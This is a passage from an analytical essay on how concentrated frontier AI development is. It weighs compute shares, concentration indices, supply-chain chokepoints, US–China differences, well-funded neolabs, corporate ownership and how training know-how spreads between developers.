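The main evidence on Anthropic's capacity is weaker because it comes from a leaked investor memo by OpenAI, which had an interest in how its rival looked. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a bigger gap. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon designed.

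Google DeepMind's compute is the hardest to estimate, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. The calculation is roughly

4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 0.46 comes from assuming that DeepMind gets 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork, which is why the range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's median estimate is higher, but DeepMind may well have had more compute. Meta's estimate is similarly uncertain because it depends on how the company divides its chips between AI research and advertising.

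Use is also hard to define when one company runs another's models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, and the chips it uses for this could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's total. The estimate leaves these chips out because OpenAI neither pays for nor controls them. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, probably about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

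### One set of estimates, two indices

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running worldwide, according to Epoch AI, and the five developers used 38% of them.

If these five developers are the whole market, the index is

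28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

If the market is all AI compute in operation and every other user is tiny, it is

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The companies are the same in both calculations, but their shares are smaller in the second because the market is larger. Squaring the shares makes the difference much bigger.

An index of 2,200, equivalent to about four and a half equal companies, measures how evenly the five largest developers divide the compute they use. It is more useful to a government that wants these developers to agree on a safety rule, because it suggests that none of them could set the terms alone. An index of 325, equivalent to about 31 equal users, measures the five developers' hold on all AI compute. It is more useful for judging whether they have taken so much that nobody else can get any.

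Even if the lower figure is right, a new developer could not easily obtain the other 62%. Smaller AI companies and people running open-weight models use some of it, and recommendation systems, image generators, robotics and biology use more. Much of this compute is under contract or in profitable use. A company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to outbid these users, and would also need many chips close together with fast connections between them.

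The lower index also depends on assuming that the other users are tiny. Counting all the AI computing that Google and Meta use for their own products, including advertising, would make each a larger single user and raise the index to a little over 500. Assuming a longer installation delay would also raise it. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers' share could have been close to half. Neither change would bring the index close to 1,800.

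### The layers behind the models

Akimitsu calculated the index for many parts of the AI supply chain. It is generally lowest for the models and much higher for the equipment and materials that chips require.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | Models released in 2025 | about 490 |
| Use of frontier models | Activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models | 1,149 |
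| Cloud computing | Revenue | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Market share | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share of three suppliers | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Market share, 90% of it TSMC's | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Market share, all of it ASML's | 10,000 |

Chip design is also very concentrated, though estimates of the leading company's share differ. Akimitsu gives one company about 86% of the market for AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The difference probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which an estimate of market sales can miss. A 60% share alone adds 3,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and an 86% share adds about 7,400, so the market is highly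 concentrated on either figure.

Google's and Amazon's chips give developers an alternative to Nvidia, but not to TSMC. The same Stanford report finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. By Akimitsu's figures, factories in Taiwan make 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025 but is still far too small to replace the Taiwanese factories. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of new chips to all five developers at once. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so the companies that own the most would have an advantage until production recovered.

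A high index does not by itself mean that a supplier can charge whatever it likes, as Akimitsu acknowledges. The price of a cheap input may hardly matter. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives gallium an index of 9,804. If gallium made up 0.01% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.09% to that cost. But the chip can't be made without gallium, so the danger is losing access to it. China showed that this could happen when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

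The AI industry's dependence on TSMC and on Chinese gallium makes it vulnerable, but is weak evidence that only a few groups develop AI. TSMC makes chips for nearly all the leading developers but does not train frontier models itself, and it could in principle be the only chipmaker for a thousand competing developers. However, governments that control such suppliers can restrict exports and so affect who gets to develop AI.

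### The United States and China

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and most of it is in the United States. Using customs records and estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China.

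Estimates of China's share vary because they count different things. The 5% ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total.

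China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. China would also suffer more than the United States from a crisis over Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply.

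The two countries are much closer in the number of models they produce, and which one leads depends heavily on which models are counted. In Akimitsu's data, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones released 68. The AI Index, which counts only "notable" models, lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

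By the country of the developer, Akimitsu's index for frontier models reaches 5,539 in 2026, compared with about 490 by individual developer in 2025. Many organisations make models, in other words, but most of them are in the same two countries. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July. The complete data for 2025 are a safer guide. With 48.2% of the models from China and 41.5% from the United States, the two countries alone contribute

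48.2² + 41.5² ≈ 4,040

The same calculation for the location of compute, using shares of 72% and 10%, gives about 5,280. Both figures are very high, the one for models because two countries with similar shares lead production, and the one for compute because one country has most of it. China's developers evidently get a lot out of limited hardware, but many of their models may also be smaller or less capable than the best American ones. Counting releases is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

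### What a count of models leaves out

This is also the main objection to the low index for developers. A count gives a small model the same weight as one that cost a hundred times as much to train, and a developer that releases eight minor models gets four times the share of one that releases two major ones. The count also leaves out models that companies use internally and never release. The 164 models counted in a year amount to more than three a week, so most of them can't have been among the very best when they came out. An index of 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares, is good evidence that many organisations can build a capable model, but little evidence of how many could build the most capable one.

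Measuring use instead of releases should help, but OpenRouter is a poor sample. Its figures exclude ChatGPT use through OpenAI's own app, and its customers can easily switch between many companies' models, which favours cheap ones. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, yet Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

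Compute is a better measure of concentration among the largest developers, since it reflects the size of a developer's research and training as well as its sales. The objection is largely right on this measure, because the index rises from 490 to about 2,200. However, that figure counts only five American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the leading Chinese developers as globally competitive despite their smaller resources, but it has not yet estimated their compute. Suppose five of them had 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Including them would lower the index to about 1,680, just under the American threshold, even though they would have only 14% of the ten companies' compute.

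The developer with the most compute does not always have the best models. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab probably had about 60% more compute than SpaceXAI and nearly as much as Anthropic, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. OpenAI, which had the highest median estimate of the five developers, used only about a ninth of the AI compute in operation worldwide.

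## Whether the leading developers are small or private

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it is not small by compute. But a developer could have a lot of compute and very few staff, or very little of either. For years, some of the people most worried about AI expected a handful of researchers to build AGI before anyone else noticed.

### The small team in a basement

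In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. The biological differences between chimpanzee and human brains are fairly small but have enormous effects. A few insights might therefore turn an unimpressive AI into one that could redesign itself, and each redesign would make the next one easier.

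Hanson replied that growth usually comes from a huge number of small innovations spread across many organisations, which buy and copy them from each other. The first people to farm or build factories gained a lot, but they did not leave everyone else permanently behind. Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that will already be valuable enough to attract many large competitors.

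Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, revived the idea of the small team in his 2025 essay *Brain in a box in a basement*. He thinks language models will fall short and that a different method, closer to how the human brain learns, will succeed with far less compute. He also expects this method to look unimpressive until very late. He guesses that once it does something striking, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A team of 50 could do 30 person-years of work in just over seven months.

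Events so far mostly support Hanson and Christiano. Companies improved their models through many separate changes, and those models attracted enormous investment well before they were close to transformative. Yudkowsky was right, though, that fairly simple, general methods could achieve a lot. Byrnes's prediction is harder to judge because it concerns a method nobody has found yet, so the size of today's developers can't refute it.

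Many small groups have tried to build AGI. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, looked for every project trying to build it and found 45, in 30 countries. Most were small or medium-sized. A second survey, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum, found 72 active projects in 37 countries in 2020. Both surveys included projects based on their aims rather than their results, so the counts are weak evidence of how many had a realistic chance. Neither survey includes Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

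### Employees and researchers

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, which draws on the company's stock market filing. It had roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and about 1,000 a year earlier. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

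Comparisons with Google are less reliable. Epoch AI explains that Google DeepMind's headcount leaves out people elsewhere in Google who do work that OpenAI's own employees do. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors.

Many of these employees are not researchers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If Anthropic's present staff were divided the same way, about 640 would be researchers. The true number is probably higher, because vacancies show where a company is growing, and many engineers also contribute to research. Still, the group that does the central research at a leading developer could be much smaller than the company.

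Roughly tens of thousands of people in the world can advance frontier AI, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He gives a range from thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and employee of an AI chip company does, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. This is a rough judgment, which Scher needed to work out how many people governments would have to monitor if they banned some kinds of AI research. The field is small compared with most industries, but too large to be one small group.

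Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much research an organisation can do. In September, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, particularly for choosing what to study. But a developer with more chips can run more agents without hiring anyone.

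Anthropic's growth fits this pattern. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the filing, that the company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold. Revenue per employee therefore rose around 15-fold. Anthropic attributes part of this increase to Claude, though a company can also sell much more software without hiring many more people.

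Anthropic spends its money mainly on computing. Its compute cost $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on personnel, including stock. A rival with almost no employees would save less than a sixth of these combined costs, so a small team does little to make frontier AI affordable.

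### The neolabs

Neolabs are young companies founded by well-known researchers to pursue long-term AI research. They are the best current test of what a small group can do. Six have raised at least $1 billion each. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines. Former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou started Reflection AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning team, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, co-founded Discovery Loop in August 2026.

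*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates when each lab will have a frontier model. A lab that releases models qualifies when one of them ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A lab that releases nothing qualifies when reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is that good. The last two columns are forecasts, with ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

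| Company | Money raised | Forecast compute, end of 2028 | Forecast date of first frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 – July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | up to $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW (0.01–0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 – never) |
| Thinking Machines | just over $2 billion | 0.9 GW (0.15–1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 – June 2041) |
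| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW (0.025–0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 – never) |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 0.21 GW (0.01–1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 – never) |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.028 GW (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 – never) |

The six compute medians add up to about 1.7 gigawatts, so all the neolabs together may have less compute at the end of 2028 than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

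Safe Superintelligence comes closest to the old picture of a small, secretive team. FutureSearch puts its staff at around 50, and it has no product. But it has raised $8 billion, or about $160 million per employee. This includes a $5 billion investment from Nvidia, which Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) attributes to a Reuters report. Safe Superintelligence expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Even so, $8 billion would cover only about ten weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure.

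Discovery Loop is even smaller, with 43 people, and has just closed its first funding round, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. It is trying to automate the cycle of proposing an idea, running the experiment and learning from the result. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports the company's claims that it has run more than 5,000 automatic improvement cycles and that each member of its team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations Dean knows. The company has published no data to support the second claim. If its staff were ten times as productive, 43 people would do the work of 430, which is less than a tenth of Anthropic's headcount, and Anthropic's employees also have AI agents to help them.

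Thinking Machines shows how vulnerable a small company can be to losing staff. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that it lost five employees in a week in January, four of them to OpenAI. By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

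Murati's company, Thinking Machines, has nevertheless agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new systems from 2027. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup* cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of data centre costs $50–60 billion to build. Thinking Machines has raised about $2 billion, so others will have to build and pay for most of this capacity. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the company was in talks to raise another $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. In November it was still preparing the round.

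Reports of Reflection AI's funding differ. FutureSearch's total of $4.6 billion includes a March round at a $25 billion valuation, but in October The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) mentioned only talks about raising $2.5 billion at that valuation. Without this round, the total is closer to $2 billion. The company has about 230 employees, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that price, $2 billion would last just over a year.

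Thinking Machines and Reflection have released models, but neither company is close to the frontier. FutureSearch gives Reflection's Beam a score of 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-best model scored 54. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest K2 model, but scores only about 25.

The forecasts warrant some caution. The top five companies are also improving, so a neolab could improve quickly and still never join them. The measure also suits companies that build language models. AMI Labs is pursuing world models, which a text-based index may barely capture, and FutureSearch acknowledges that its measures might miss the company's success. The wide ranges are appropriate, since nobody has much of a record of forecasting companies like these.

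FutureSearch argues that people who invest in neolabs must expect progress in language models to level off, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence first. This is too strong, because an investor who gives a neolab a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion can reasonably value that chance at $10 billion, even while expecting a larger rival to win.

Anthropic is a precedent for a neolab reaching the frontier. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, and five years later investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. But it reached the frontier by becoming a very large company, and it started when leading developers spent far less on compute. A neolab trying to repeat this today would have to catch up with rivals whose spending on compute is growing three- or fourfold each year.

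### Whether a new idea would favour a small group

If current methods are enough for transformative AI, the neolabs are unlikely to build it first. Larger developers can train more models, run more experiments and serve more users. A small company could compensate by using its compute more efficiently, but it would have to be many times more efficient.

Small groups would have a better chance if transformative AI still required a new idea. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. They trained it on two cheap graphics cards made for computer games. Companies with much more money did most of the work that followed.

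Researchers still develop many useful ideas with little compute. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of full speed would take less than four days to do that many operations. Neolabs and many universities can easily afford this.

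However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so a small group with a new idea still needs a large computer to find out whether it matters. Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A researcher with eight chips might abandon an idea that would have greatly improved a much larger model, or waste a year on one that stops helping as models grow.

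It may then need an even larger one to use it. Sutskever explained the Nvidia deal by saying that Safe Superintelligence had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He thinks AI now needs ideas more than scale, but he still wants ten times as much compute.

A simple calculation shows how good the idea would have to be. FutureSearch's median forecast gives Safe Superintelligence 0.29 gigawatts at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards about 10 gigawatts, roughly 34 times as much. A method that made training ten times as efficient would still leave Safe Superintelligence behind. One that made it 100 times as efficient would put the company ahead by a factor of about three, but only until OpenAI learned the method too. OpenAI would then be ahead by a factor of 34 again. (The calculation assumes that each company devotes the same share of its compute to training, and that the method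 works equally well at both scales.)

Byrnes would object that his brain-like method might need so little compute that this disadvantage would hardly matter. Human brains, which run on about 20 watts, show that efficient learning is possible. But evolution shaped those brains over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that process a developer would have to repeat. If the method also needed little compute to run, one small group could in principle produce enough AI workers to transform an economy. If running it took as much compute as running today's agents, the group would need far more chips than it has, even if training took little.

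Larger developers may also find the idea first. They employ more researchers and can use AI agents to run more experiments on spare compute. But a small group might be more willing to pursue an unfashionable approach, because it doesn't have to protect a product that earns billions. So a small group could plausibly supply a missing idea, but is much less likely to turn it into transformative AI without a large partner.

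Most neolabs already have such partners. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Ineffable, as well as in OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Discovery Loop, and Google has invested in Ineffable. Because of these stakes, a breakthrough at a neolab would probably benefit some of the largest companies in the industry, though the stakes do not give either company control. Nvidia also saw some of Safe Superintelligence's closely guarded research before investing.

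### Companies and universities

"Private" can mean that an organisation is not a university, is not listed on a stock exchange, or is not owned by a government. The claim about private groups is strongest in the first sense. Universities released most of the important machine-learning models until 2014. By 2025, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced over 90% of notable models.

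Lack of compute explains much of the change. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews two studies of the problem. In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed described a "de-democratisation" of AI research, in which large companies and elite universities gained ground while everyone else lost it. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that unequal access to compute threatened academics' ability to contribute and to check companies' claims. Marciniak adds that companies' donations of cloud computing can help universities but also steer their research towards topics that suit the donors.

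K2-Horizon shows what a well-funded university can still do. Training its largest model required about

6 × 24 billion active parameters × 15.1 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

for pretraining. That is far more than most universities could afford, but less than 1% of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Academics can therefore still build and study large models. They can also invent methods that need only a few chips to test, so industry's lead in finished models probably exaggerates its lead in ideas.

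### Companies on the stock market

Most of the leading developers are no longer privately held. Google and Meta have been on the stock market for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed on 19 November with an initial public offering that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes as the largest in history. Of the five largest American developers, only OpenAI is still privately held.

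OpenAI also intends to go public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but has not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that it does not plan to list before 2027. It will probably need the money, since CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that it is on track to use up $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion next year. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. That is about six times as much as the six neolabs have raised between them, even on the higher count for Reflection.

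Anthropic's offering was similar in size. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought in another $26 billion. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, more than eight times the total from both sales.

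A stock market listing makes a developer more open, but one person or a small group of executives can still control its most important decisions. Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs and its internal use of Claude, which outsiders could previously only guess. But the shares in its public offering amounted to only about 5% of the company at the offering price. At Meta, ordinary shareholders have little power because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes.

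Chinese developers are also moving toward public listings. DeepSeek was close to raising about $12 billion in October and plans to list in 2027, and Moonshot expects to list early that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*.

### Governments as investors and customers

No government owns any of the five largest American developers, so they are private in the sense that matters most for comparisons with nuclear weapons. But governments are becoming more involved with AI companies, including some of the neolabs.

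Britain has bought a stake in one developer, Ineffable. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, with money from two public bodies, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested $20 million, or about 0.4% of the company's value. The government's Sovereign AI Fund has not disclosed how much it invested, but it usually invests £1 million to £10 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*. An investment of £10 million would give the fund roughly 0.3% of the company.

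Stakes this small give the government little say in what Ineffable does. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, calls Ineffable "a company at the very frontier of AI". That description fits its founder's reputation better than the company's results so far. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million for all its investments, which would pay for about six days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. According to its *Backing British AI Startups*, the fund also offers companies up to a million hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. That is useful for testing ideas but far too little to train a frontier model.

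The American government is involved more as a customer and a promoter. According to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, Reflection has deals with several federal agencies, and in March officials brokered an agreement for the company to help South Korea develop its own AI. Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI and Anthropic were each advertising ten jobs in government sales. A large customer can influence what a company builds, and a government can also make laws the company has to follow. But the companies still employ the researchers, choose the training runs and hold the model weights.

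## How far methods and know-how stay inside a few companies

A company can hold the weights of the best models without being the only one that knows how to make them. Many engineers understand how an airliner works, but two companies build most of the large ones because factories and certification cost so much. With Coca-Cola, many independent bottlers produce the drink, but one company keeps the formula secret. AI could resemble either case. If the methods are common knowledge, the leaders are ahead mainly because they have more chips. If the methods are secret, a leak could end the lead, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the technologies for transformative AI are in place because they would not know what those technologies are.

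### How methods spread

The easiest way to learn a method is to read about it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the GRPO algorithm in 2024, and many other groups now use it to train reasoning models. But papers usually leave out many practical details, such as which settings failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from crashing.

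Open-weight models make some of that detail public, because anyone can inspect their architecture and train them further. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026, it also released a technical report, some of its fastest low-level code and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Weights alone don't reveal the training data or the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Even so, City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that Meta, once the main American publisher of large open-weight models, switched to a closed one in April, partly because other developers were using its Llama architecture without permission.

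A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek described doing this in its January 2025 paper on R1, its first major reasoning model. It used R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model through large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the model scored 47%.

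DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a rival can do the same with answers it gets as a paying customer. This is one reason companies hide part of what their models produce. When OpenAI released o1, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing users the full chain of thought. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that Moonshot distilled Claude to some extent, though he thinks this explains only part of K3's performance. The Decoder notes that K3 did much worse in mathematics and on an independent British test of hacking skills than its headline scores suggested. Distillation could explain this, but so could Moonshot having concentrated on other skills.

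Some know-how spreads only when the people who have it move to a new company or country. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. Those papers were public, but few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Researchers who stay in China or Europe are more likely to develop their know-how at companies there.

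Finally, a second group can find the same method independently. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but about four months after it released a preview, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 with simple rewards for correct answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot published a similar approach within days of DeepSeek. Both companies already knew from OpenAI that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning worked, which saved them from spending years on alternatives.

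AI may make it easier for companies to rediscover each other's methods. Anthropic's model found its method for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation. If two companies' agents can independently solve the same famous problem within weeks, they can probably also work out some of each other's training methods, at least where a quick experiment shows whether an idea works.

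### What the companies keep to themselves

Developers now publish much less about their best models than they did when GPT-3 came out. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026). That count can include open-weight models, so it overstates how many are completely closed.

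The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025 the researchers made the criteria more demanding and assessed a somewhat different group of companies, so disclosure itself may have fallen by less than the scores did.

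Companies also keep some models to themselves. METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models from 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had finished training at least three months earlier and was still unreleased. A developer may hold a model back to test its safety, because it costs too much to serve, or because a newer one is about to replace it. In each case, the developer's own researchers can use the model, but competitors cannot test or distil it.

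The clearest sign that unpublished methods matter is Anthropic's redaction of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR submitted about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

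If Anthropic is right, its competitors don't yet know everything it knows, and a written description would be enough to help them. Competitors that already have the compute to apply the methods, such as OpenAI and Google, would gain the most. But Anthropic's judgment is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. The company was two weeks from its stock market listing and had little to lose by redacting a paragraph. It also can't know what its rivals have already discovered, so it has reason to hide some things they already know.

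The redactions also suggest that an advantage in know-how is fragile. If a few pages could speed up a competitor, so could a departing employee who remembers their contents. An advantage in chips is much harder to lose this way.

In October, before METR's report came out, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives METR access to much of the company. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Earlier in the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

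### How far behind open-weight models are

Since the leaders' methods are partly hidden, outsiders usually measure how fast know-how spreads by its results. They ask how long after a closed model someone releases an open-weight model that is just as good:

lag on a given day = that day − the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high as the best open-weight model

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a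 better open-weight model appears, so comparing a lag at release with a lag on a later date can be misleading.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
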